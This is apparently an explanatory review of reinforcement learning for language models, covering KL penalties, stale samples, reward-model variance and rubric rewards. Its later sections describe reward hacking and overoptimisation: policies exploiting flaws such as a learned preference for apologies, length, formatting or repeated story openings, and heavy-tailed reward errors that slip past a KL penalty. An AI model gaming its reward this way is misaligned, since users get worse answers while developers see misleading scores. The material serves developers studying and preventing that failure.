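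Whether the mistake matters depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, using K3 in the loss gave about the same reward for a given KL divergence as using the correct gradient, probably because the two directions of KL are nearly equal when the models are close. They then trained a model of the same size only to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. With K3 in the loss, the model made little progress, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, and versions that accounted for later tokens reduced it faster.

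In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found larger differences in ordinary training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using RLOO's advantages and four values of β. Putting K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at all four values. With K1 in the loss, training was unstable at some values and otherwise performed about as well as with no penalty, as the mathematics predicts.

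K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave better models. With β at 0.05, it improved Qwen's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data, relative to K3 in the loss. Llama's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. K1 in the reward, the best choice in these tests, was also what InstructGPT used for RLHF in 2022, before GRPO popularised K3 in the loss.

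Lower values of β did better in both stable settings, so these mathematics runs give little reason to use a strong KL penalty. But removing the penalty altogether can be risky. In a seven-token version of Kaddour's toy task that rewarded only a perfect sequence, GRPO's error rate was 14.5% with a KL penalty and 66.6% without one.

Developers can also loosen the limit by replacing the reference model with the current policy from time to time. If each round of training reached its optimum, k rounds with the same KL coefficient β would give the same policy as one round with β divided by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference model with lowering β in RLHF. The two methods led to similar reward model scores, but resetting gave significantly higher true reward. This equivalence describes only the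 endpoint of training, so the difference must come from how training gets there.

### Why samples are rarely on-policy

Samples go out of date when developers make several updates from each batch or generate text while updating the weights. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 processors generated completions while 16 trained the policy.

They compared two ways of organising this work. In the more common way, the generators write a large batch and the trainers make up to eight updates from it. By the eighth update, the completions come from a policy that is seven updates old. In PipelineRL, the generators run continuously and receive new weights as soon as an update finishes, even in the middle of a completion, so one completion can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. The stored calculations for the earlier tokens still come from the old weights. The trainers pause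 if they get too far ahead, and limits of four and eight updates worked equally well.

PipelineRL reached a given level of performance with much less computing power, because processors spent less time idle. Khatri and colleagues also suggest that its samples are closer to on-policy. Their main text reports similar final performance for the two methods, but an appendix says the choice of method does change it.

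A KL penalty can partly compensate for stale samples. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with three levels of delay between sampling and training. Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilized it, even with β at only 0.005. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics problems. None of the penalties has an exactly correct gradient when samples are stale, so the evidence for using them here is purely experimental. The results also show that limiting how far the policy moves over the whole run can help when individual updates rely on old data.

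Rounding differences between the generating and training software would make samples slightly off-policy even if every machine had the latest weights. If each token's probability is off by a random 0.1%, the errors mostly cancel, and the probability of a 10,000-token completion is typically off by about 10%, but errors that were all in the same direction would compound.

These errors enter the importance ratio directly if its denominator comes from the generating software. Developers often have the training software recalculate the old probabilities, which removes the rounding difference from the ratio. But the completions still come from the generator's slightly different distribution, and recalculation doesn't correct for that. Zheng and colleagues expect GSPO to tolerate rounding differences well enough that developers could skip recalculation, because it uses the probabilities of whole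 completions, but they report no test of this.

MiniMax traced much of the problem to the policy's final layer, which produces the token probabilities, and fixed it by using 32-bit numbers there in both programs. When Khatri and colleagues added this correction to their baseline, the estimated final pass rate on mathematics problems rose from 52% to 61%, a larger difference than most changes to the algorithm itself made.

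### Predicting performance from smaller runs

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on these comparisons, where one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The researchers measured the share of correct answers to 1,000 held-out problems and fitted this curve, in which C is the computing power used and R₀ the starting performance:

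R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

A is the ceiling that performance approaches with unlimited training, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply performance rises. The standard version of ScaleRL, which combines the best choices, had a ceiling of 0.61, a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. On this curve, it would reach 90% of its possible gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000. Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling to 0.645 but also raised C_mid to 11,272, so that version would reach only about a third of its possible gain after 8,000 GPU-hours. A short comparison could therefore easily favor the standard version, even though the version with longer answers has the higher ceiling.

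Their largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. Three identical smaller runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the estimated ceiling. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. When fitted to the same first half, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but performance levelled off near 65%.

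The study tested many choices twice, first by adding each one to a baseline similar to GRPO and later by removing it from the finished recipe.

| Choice | Added to the baseline | Removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO in place of DAPO's loss | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower progress |
| 32-bit final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little change for the 8-billion-parameter model |
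| PipelineRL | Mainly faster progress | Similar ceiling |
| Leaving out prompts whose completions all score the same | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation | Little change | Similar ceiling |

The same choice could therefore raise the ceiling of a weak recipe but affect only the speed of a strong one. CISPO and the 32-bit layer may partly fix the same instability, so either might be enough. But Khatri and colleagues recommend keeping both, because the 32-bit layer helped when they trained a larger mixture-of-experts model. That model also had a much higher ceiling, 0.71, and surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the compute. Larger batches also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress.

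Researchers with less computing power may never see the curve flatten, because most runs stop long before then, as *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. The paper also compares the curve with a simpler formula in which performance rises with the logarithm of computing power. Both fitted the existing data very well. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to twice the computing power, but those for coding and planning varied more. Khatri and colleagues also mostly tested predictions over a doubling, so neither study shows that a small university experiment can predict the result of a run 100 times larger.

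### What carries over to human preferences

The scaling study used only mathematics and code with checkable answers, and its algorithm had no KL penalty. Its curve also assumes that performance rises towards a ceiling. A reward model's score has no natural maximum, so to apply the method to RLHF, researchers would have to fit the curve to a separate measure of quality. Even then, a curve that can only rise might not fit, because overoptimisation can lower quality.

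The errors in KL gradients are algebraic and involve only the policy and the reference model, so they are the same for any reward. Stale samples and rounding differences also arise wherever developers use the same software. Khatri and colleagues credit the asynchronous approach to 2024 work on RLHF. The effects may differ in size, however, because noise in the ratios builds up with length, so much less of it accumulates in a chat reply of a few hundred tokens than in a 12,000-token chain of reasoning.

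Direct evidence from experiments with learned rewards suggests caution about applying these fixes to RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues got slightly better results without PPO's clipping. Xu and colleagues found that the changes that made PPO work on programming problems barely helped in dialogue.

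## What makes a reward model useful for training

If changes to the optimiser do little for dialogue, the reward model is worth examining next. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the higher score to the completion people chose. Those pairs come from a fixed dataset, often of completions written by other models. During training, the reward model scores only what the policy writes, so it also has to agree with human judgement on those completions. The policy learns from the gaps between scores as well as their order, so the scores need to be spread out over the completions it is likely to produce.

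High accuracy on held-out pairs guarantees neither of these. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models for the same policy, Pythia-2.8B. They simulated human judges with ArmoRM, a public reward model, and used its scores as the gold reward. The training pairs were the policy's own completions for some prompts and came from the UltraFeedback dataset for the rest.

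| Prompts with the policy's own completions | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Variance of scores over the policy's completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |

A team that compared these models on UltraFeedback pairs would choose the one in the bottom row, which was the least accurate on the policy's own completions and gave them the most similar scores.

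### Why the gaps between scores matter

Suppose a policy writes completions A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and C is the best. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.05 and 0.1. Both rank every pair correctly. If each completion has its own adjustable weight, the gradient for that weight is the completion's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. The average is 0.2 under the first reward model and 0.02 under the second, so each gradient is ten times as large under the first.

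| Completion | Probability | Wide score | Gradient | Narrow score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | −0.14 | 0 | −0.014 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

The narrow scores make every gradient ten times smaller. With a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty, one update raises the probability of C from 0.100 to 0.117 using the wide scores, but only to 0.102 using the narrow ones. The difference would not matter in best-of-n sampling, which generates several completions and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores affects the result.

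Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance, which is 0.11 for the wide scores and 0.0011 for the narrow ones. They prove a lower bound on the time a policy gradient needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. This bound is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 100 times smaller makes it about 4.6 times longer. It applies to both the gold reward and the reward model's own score, however accurate the reward model is. Low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly once training starts.

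A very inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. For example, a reward model might score the best of 1,000 possible completions far above the rest but rank the other 999 backwards. It would order only 999 of the 499,500 pairs correctly, or 0.2%, but training would still move quickly towards the best completion, provided the policy already writes it occasionally. A perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if it gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, because the variance of the rewards depends on which completions the policy writes. These last two results assume that each completion has its own parameter and that training uses exact gradients, neither of which is true of real language models.

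They therefore tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO against the five reward models and a sixth, a flattened copy of the gold reward. The copy kept every ranking, so it was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.111. Training against it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against the less accurate models. After one epoch, gains in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gains best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy does not establish a general rule, because there were only six reward models and the flattened one was built to show that an accurate model can be poor for training.

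For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than gains from the gold reward, and could reverse. High reward variance also does not help when the scores are wrong. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, and the least accurate had the highest variance every time. Training on it produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in gold reward.

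### Normalising the scores

If the narrow scores are only in smaller units, a developer can simply multiply them by ten. Razin and colleagues had already put their reward models on a common scale, so units do not explain their results. The problem is harder when a reward model separates most texts well but gives nearly equal scores to the ones this policy writes for a particular prompt. GRPO deals with that by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) credits this division with making training more stable.

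Dividing narrowly spread scores by their standard deviation also amplifies their noise. Suppose both reward models in the example make random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors account for about 2% of the variance in the wide scores and 69% in the narrow ones, so most of what the policy learns from the narrow scores is error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that, other things being equal, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

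Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a learned reward model with and without the division. Removing it raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts. GPT-4o judged both.

In the mathematics runs, where answers were either right or wrong, dividing by the group's standard deviation made little difference. A calculation in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) helps explain why. When a group of eight completions contains both passes and failures, the standard deviation of its rewards is always between 0.35 and 0.54, so the division can change the weight of one such group relative to another by a factor of at most 1.5. Learned scores have no such limit because they can be arbitrarily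 close together.

It is safer to increase the spread of scores by changing the reward model's training data or the choice of prompts. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training the reward model entirely on the policy's own completions doubled the variance and raised accuracy on those completions from 58.7% to 66.0%. Developers can also choose prompts on which the scores already differ. *MMR1* (2025) proposes this after proving that REINFORCE can be expected to make more progress on prompts with higher reward variance.

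### What benchmark scores predict

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, measures accuracy on pairs of completions. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good completion out of four, so guessing scores 25%. One category also tests the gaps between scores. For a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. It should also leave a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones, so that training does not push the policy towards "red" at the expense of "green".

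RewardBench 2 also tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in best-of-n sampling. A supervised version of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, generated 16 completions per prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected one. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions.

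Benchmark scores predicted the results of RL much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. PPO did worse with very weak reward models, but it performed about as well as DPO with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Ivison and colleagues had also found that reward models with different accuracies often led to similar policies.

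Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly in RL training. Performance fell sharply when the reward model and the policy were built from different models, such as Llama Instruct and Tülu 3, even though those two share a base model. It also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in RL. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap caused by the different starting models. These results fit the theory that the right reward model depends on the policy, although Malik and colleagues did not isolate reward variance as the cause. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of downloading the finished model.

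### Reward models that write their judgements

An ordinary reward model reads a completion and outputs a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgment as text. It typically reads a prompt with two completions, discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each, and ends with a token that names the better one. Training makes the token that matches the human choice more likely. Writing out the discussion draws on the language model's existing reasoning ability and lets it use more computation on each comparison.

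RL algorithms still need a number for each completion. The usual solution is to compare the completion with a reference answer and use the probability of the token that declares it the winner. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that this loses most of the benefit. They trained both kinds of reward model on the same human-labelled comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. The generative one was much better at ranking completions but only slightly better as a reward for RL. After the model writes out its reasoning, the probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, so a good completion and an excellent one can get nearly the same reward.

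They proposed using only the verdicts. In one version, the reward model compares the policy's completions for a prompt with one another, and each completion gets a reward proportional to its number of wins. In the other, it compares each completion with a fixed set of "anchors", answers from a frozen reference policy. The reward model can also judge each pair several times and take a majority vote. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with GRPO, with reward models of the same size.

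| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| DPO | 29.8 | 7.0 | 48.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Generative, token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Generative, anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| Generative, anchors and eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

Changing how the reward model's judgements were converted into rewards helped more than changing the type of reward model. But it takes much more computation. With eight completions, eight anchors and eight votes, the reward model writes 512 judgements per prompt, whereas an ordinary one outputs eight scores. The gains on AlpacaEval are also based on an AI model's preferences rather than people's.

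Counting wins within a group discards information about how much better one completion is than another. Any clear ranking of four completions gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether they differ slightly or greatly in quality. GRPO has the same weakness because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Counting wins against anchors should preserve more of the difference, because two similar completions will usually beat about the same number of anchors. Still, the two ways of counting performed about equally well in most of the tests.

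Generative reward models are not always better at ranking. On RewardBench 2 in mid-2025, an ordinary reward model with only 8 billion parameters had the top score, 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5, although it was well ahead on mathematics. A written explanation also doesn't prove that the judgement is sound. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) cites recent studies in which generative reward models reached the right verdict for unreliable reasons. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two designs by having one model write the reasoning and another read it and output a score.

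### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric breaks the judgement into criteria for a particular prompt. For a condolence letter, the criteria might be that it names the person who died (3 points), avoids unwanted advice (2 points) and offers specific help (1 point). A language model acts as the judge and checks each criterion, so a letter that meets only the first two gets 5 points out of 6, or 0.83. Developers can see why a completion got its score, which they cannot do with an ordinary reward model. But the reward depends heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

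People can write the criteria, or a model can learn to write them. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each prompt and another uses it to compare two completions. The training reward is 1 if the verdict matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise. This method also learns from preference pairs, so errors in the pairs can affect the rubrics too.

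Rubrics can also give partial credit where a pass-or-fail reward would give GRPO nothing to learn from. Bansal (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, uses them to train a financial-services system that rewrites users' search queries. The reward combines criteria from subject experts with measures of how well the search worked, so one failed rewrite can still score higher than another. The RL training section of *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either reward alone.

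Rubric scores move in steps, which creates a problem with GRPO. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, and in a group of eight completions, seven score 0.7 and one scores 0.8. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the highest-scoring completion gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same advantage. If the judge was wrong to credit the highest-scoring completion with the extra criterion, the whole update for the prompt reinforces that mistake.

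### Predicting the effect of a change to the reward model

When a policy picks up a bad habit, such as filling its answers with headings, developers often change the reward model. They usually have to do another RL run to find out whether the change worked. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result from samples of the current policy. The method scores the same completions with the old and new reward models, then calculates, for each prompt, the covariance between a feature of the completions and the change in their scores.

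Suppose four completions have 0, 2, 4 and 6 headings, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1. The average number of headings is 3 and the average change is zero, so the covariance between headings and score change is (−3 × −0.1 + 3 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.15. Because the covariance is positive, the policy should use more headings than it would have under the old reward model.

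The prediction follows from how policy gradients work. In an idealised small update with step size η, a completion's probability changes in proportion to how far its score is above or below average. The average of any feature f therefore changes by about

η · Cov(f, r)

where r is the reward model's score. If f is the score itself, the covariance is the reward variance. If f is the gold reward g, it is

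Cov(g, r) = corr(g, r) · sd(g) · sd(r)

The correlation measures how well the reward model agrees with the gold reward on the policy's own completions, and sd(r) measures the spread of the reward model's scores. A reward model needs a high correlation and a large spread to improve the policy quickly. The formula does not include accuracy on completions from other sources.

To test their forecasts, Wang, Zhang and colleagues made eight versions of a reward model that gave more or less credit for headings and bold text, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. They made these versions using pairs of answers that differed in only one of these features. They also retrained a ninth version, the placebo, without changing its preferences. They then trained six Qwen policies with 1.7 billion parameters against each of the nine versions, for a total of 54 runs, and fixed every forecast before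 the runs began.

The researchers excluded two of the eight edits, under a rule set in advance, because they made answers grow out of control. For the other six, the covariance method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which its forecast was consistent. It explained 82% of the variation in formatting and length after 200 steps. A simpler method, which measures how much the score changes when each feature is deleted from an answer, explained 50%. Most of the difference was in length, where the covariance method explained 84% and the simpler method 7%. A reward model that gives more credit for headings may also give more to the longer answers that contain them, and deleting the headings does not reveal this.

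The effects of these features are also not additive. Deleting headings and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49. Much of the effect therefore came from having any of this formatting at all.

The forecasts also worked for ordinary replacements of the reward model. When the researchers switched three policies to reward models trained on more data or built from a different base model, their method explained 66% of the change without refitting. It explained 75% in a set of GRPO runs.

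Quality was harder to predict over a long training run. The researchers used two stronger reward models as the gold reward and forecast how each edit would change the gap between the training score and the gold reward. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so a team that ranked the edits after a 30-step trial would have got the later order wrong. The order of the three replacement reward models did not change. In exploratory analyses, the reversal was associated with how far the policy had moved, and the policy moved furthest after edits that reduced the credit for headings. The researchers suggest recalculating the covariance during training, but all their evidence comes from one small policy and one main family of reward models.

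### Length bias and disagreement between annotators

Reward models tend to give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted text, even when it is no better, and the same experiments show how persistent this bias can be. All three replacement reward models improved the gold reward early in training, but they also made answers longer and more heavily formatted. The gold reward came from other reward models, which may have the same bias, so some of the apparent improvement could be due to length. Length bias can also make reward variance misleading. If the policy's answers vary in length, a reward model that favours long ones will give them widely different scores, and training will quickly make the answers longer.

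A longer answer is sometimes better, so removing all credit for length would also be a mistake. People disagree about how much detail they want, and a single score cannot satisfy all of them. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains a generative reward model to judge whether AI agents handle personal information properly. It converts each annotator's vote to a number from −2 to 2 and trains on the average. Like a Bradley–Terry score, the average does not show whether people disagreed or were indifferent. It is 0 if two annotators clearly prefer one response and two clearly prefer the other, but it is also 0 if all four vote for a tie.

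Small panels can also get the majority preference wrong. If 60% of people prefer a completion, a random panel of five will vote for the other one about 32% of the time. Training on that vote teaches a reward model the wrong preference, and testing on it counts a correct prediction as an error.

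## How optimising a reward model too hard lowers quality

Training against a reward model usually improves a policy's answers at first, but if it continues for long enough, the answers can get worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation. In a 2023 ICML talk, which Lambert reported in Interconnects, John Schulman described it as optimising a stand-in so that the true objective will "get better, then get worse". It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

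In a small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), optimising the same reward can first raise quality and then lower it. A reference model writes completions A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality, but a flaw in the reward model adds 0.4 for C. The rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst completion has the highest reward. The table shows the optimal policy as the KL penalty weakens, calculated with the closed-form solution behind DPO.

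| KL coefficient | A | B | C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 28% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from B to A, which improves quality. C is still too rare for its inflated reward to matter much. Once B has almost disappeared, most of the remaining gain in reward comes from writing C more often.

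### Overfitting and reward hacking

A model overfits when it does well on its training data but poorly on new data from the same distribution. Testing on new prompts reveals overfitting, but it may not reveal overoptimisation, because the reward model can overrate the policy's answers to new prompts too. In his course slides, Lambert describes overoptimisation as a problem of measurement, not generalisation. The training reward can keep climbing after other evaluations have peaked and begun to fall.

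Reward hacking means exploiting a specific flaw in the reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to completions containing apologies. A policy that adds apologies to every answer is hacking that reward model. Overoptimisation is the overall pattern in which the score rises while quality falls, whether because of one such flaw or many small errors. Researchers don't always separate the two terms. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) classes overoptimisation of reward models as a special case of reward hacking.

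### Measuring the decline

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation before 2022, but measuring it carefully would have taken too many human judgements. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of completions, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model and tracked the gold reward, which the policy's training never used.

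They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used the KL divergence, which for best-of-n has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 completions therefore amounts to 5.9 nats, and doubling n adds about 0.7. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold reward followed these curves:

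best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes the gain end sooner.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several against their data, so the formulas describe the results without explaining them. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

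### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − 2βd, so the reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak gain is 1, at d = 2. The KL divergence there is 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 completions. Choosing the best of 22,000 would reduce the gain to 0.75, and choosing the best of 24 million would be no better than taking a single random completion.

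For RL, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

and its height is βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, d is e^1.5, or about 4.5, and the KL divergence is e³, or about 20 nats. The gain is 1.79 at the peak, falls to 1.35 by 64 nats and disappears at 148 nats. These coefficients are also only illustrative, so the heights of the two peaks say nothing about which method is better.

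The RL peak's position is very sensitive to β. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from 20 nats to 7.4, so a stopping point that suits one reward model could be far too late for another. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α for RL hardly changed. Policies could therefore train for longer against larger reward models before quality fell, and reached a higher peak.

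More comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for their effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over a small dataset did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

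RL moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. At equal scores from the trained reward model, the methods looked more alike, and RL eventually reached a higher gold reward. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

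### What a simulated judge can miss

According to Interconnects, Lambert doubted that simulated gold rewards could substitute for real ones, while Schulman found the scaling laws fairly convincing. Gao and colleagues accept part of the objection. Their experiment measures the gap between a trained reward model and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" includes an example of how far gold scores can be from actual quality. The prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 completions was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher score from the trained reward model but a gold score of −0.34, a pattern consistent with ordinary overoptimisation. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was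 higher than that of the correct answer.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, report a similar problem in creative writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy's highest-rated version began with the same line. The gold model, which has 32 billion parameters, judged stories in pairs, a procedure that does not penalise repetition across prompts. If the trained reward model and the gold model share a weakness, exploiting it raises both scores, so a simulated experiment can show quality peaking later than it does.

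### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the reward model are not enough to explain the decline. Suppose its score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. If selection raises the score by s, the gold reward should rise on average by

s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When the noise in the reward model's scores has the same variance as the gold reward, half of the apparent improvement is real, and choosing a higher score never lowers the expected gold reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error is even less harmful, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Quality falls only if the errors favour worse completions as optimisation goes on.

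Distribution shift, the growing difference between the reward model's training data and the policy's completions, can cause errors in the reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better without limit.

Suppose that, compared with a 100-word answer, a 200-word answer is 1 point better, a 400-word answer is 2 points better, and an 800-word answer is no better. A simple reward model that gives a fixed credit per word, trained only on answers of 100 to 200 words, learns to add 1 point per 100 words. It therefore overrates the 800-word answer by 7 points. More comparisons of short answers would not correct this error, because they fit the same rule.

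Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF may never reach the best policy, however much preference data it has. Standard training finds the reward model that best fits human preferences between the starting policy's completions. If no available reward model matches human preferences exactly, a different one will usually fit better on the current policy's completions. Every policy gradient update after the first then uses the wrong reward model.

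Ackermann and colleagues demonstrated over-optimisation with a policy that chose points on a plane and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked points well near the starting policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away, and the true reward rose and then fell. Such a small network makes the problem unusually severe. A larger reward model can match the true preferences more closely everywhere, which fits the finding that β fell as reward models grew. Ackermann and colleagues also propose reweighting the old comparisons to suit the current policy.

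### Errors too large for a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail to contain a reward model's errors if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. In symbols, for an error X and every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A policy can exploit such errors while behaving normally almost all the time. Suppose one completion in 100 is overrated by at least 1,000 and the rest are like the reference model's. The average reward rises by about 10 or more, but true quality need not improve. The KL divergence from the reference model depends on how often that model would produce completions overrated by this much. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, with a light one, where it is e^(−x).

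| Size of error | How often the policy exploits it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

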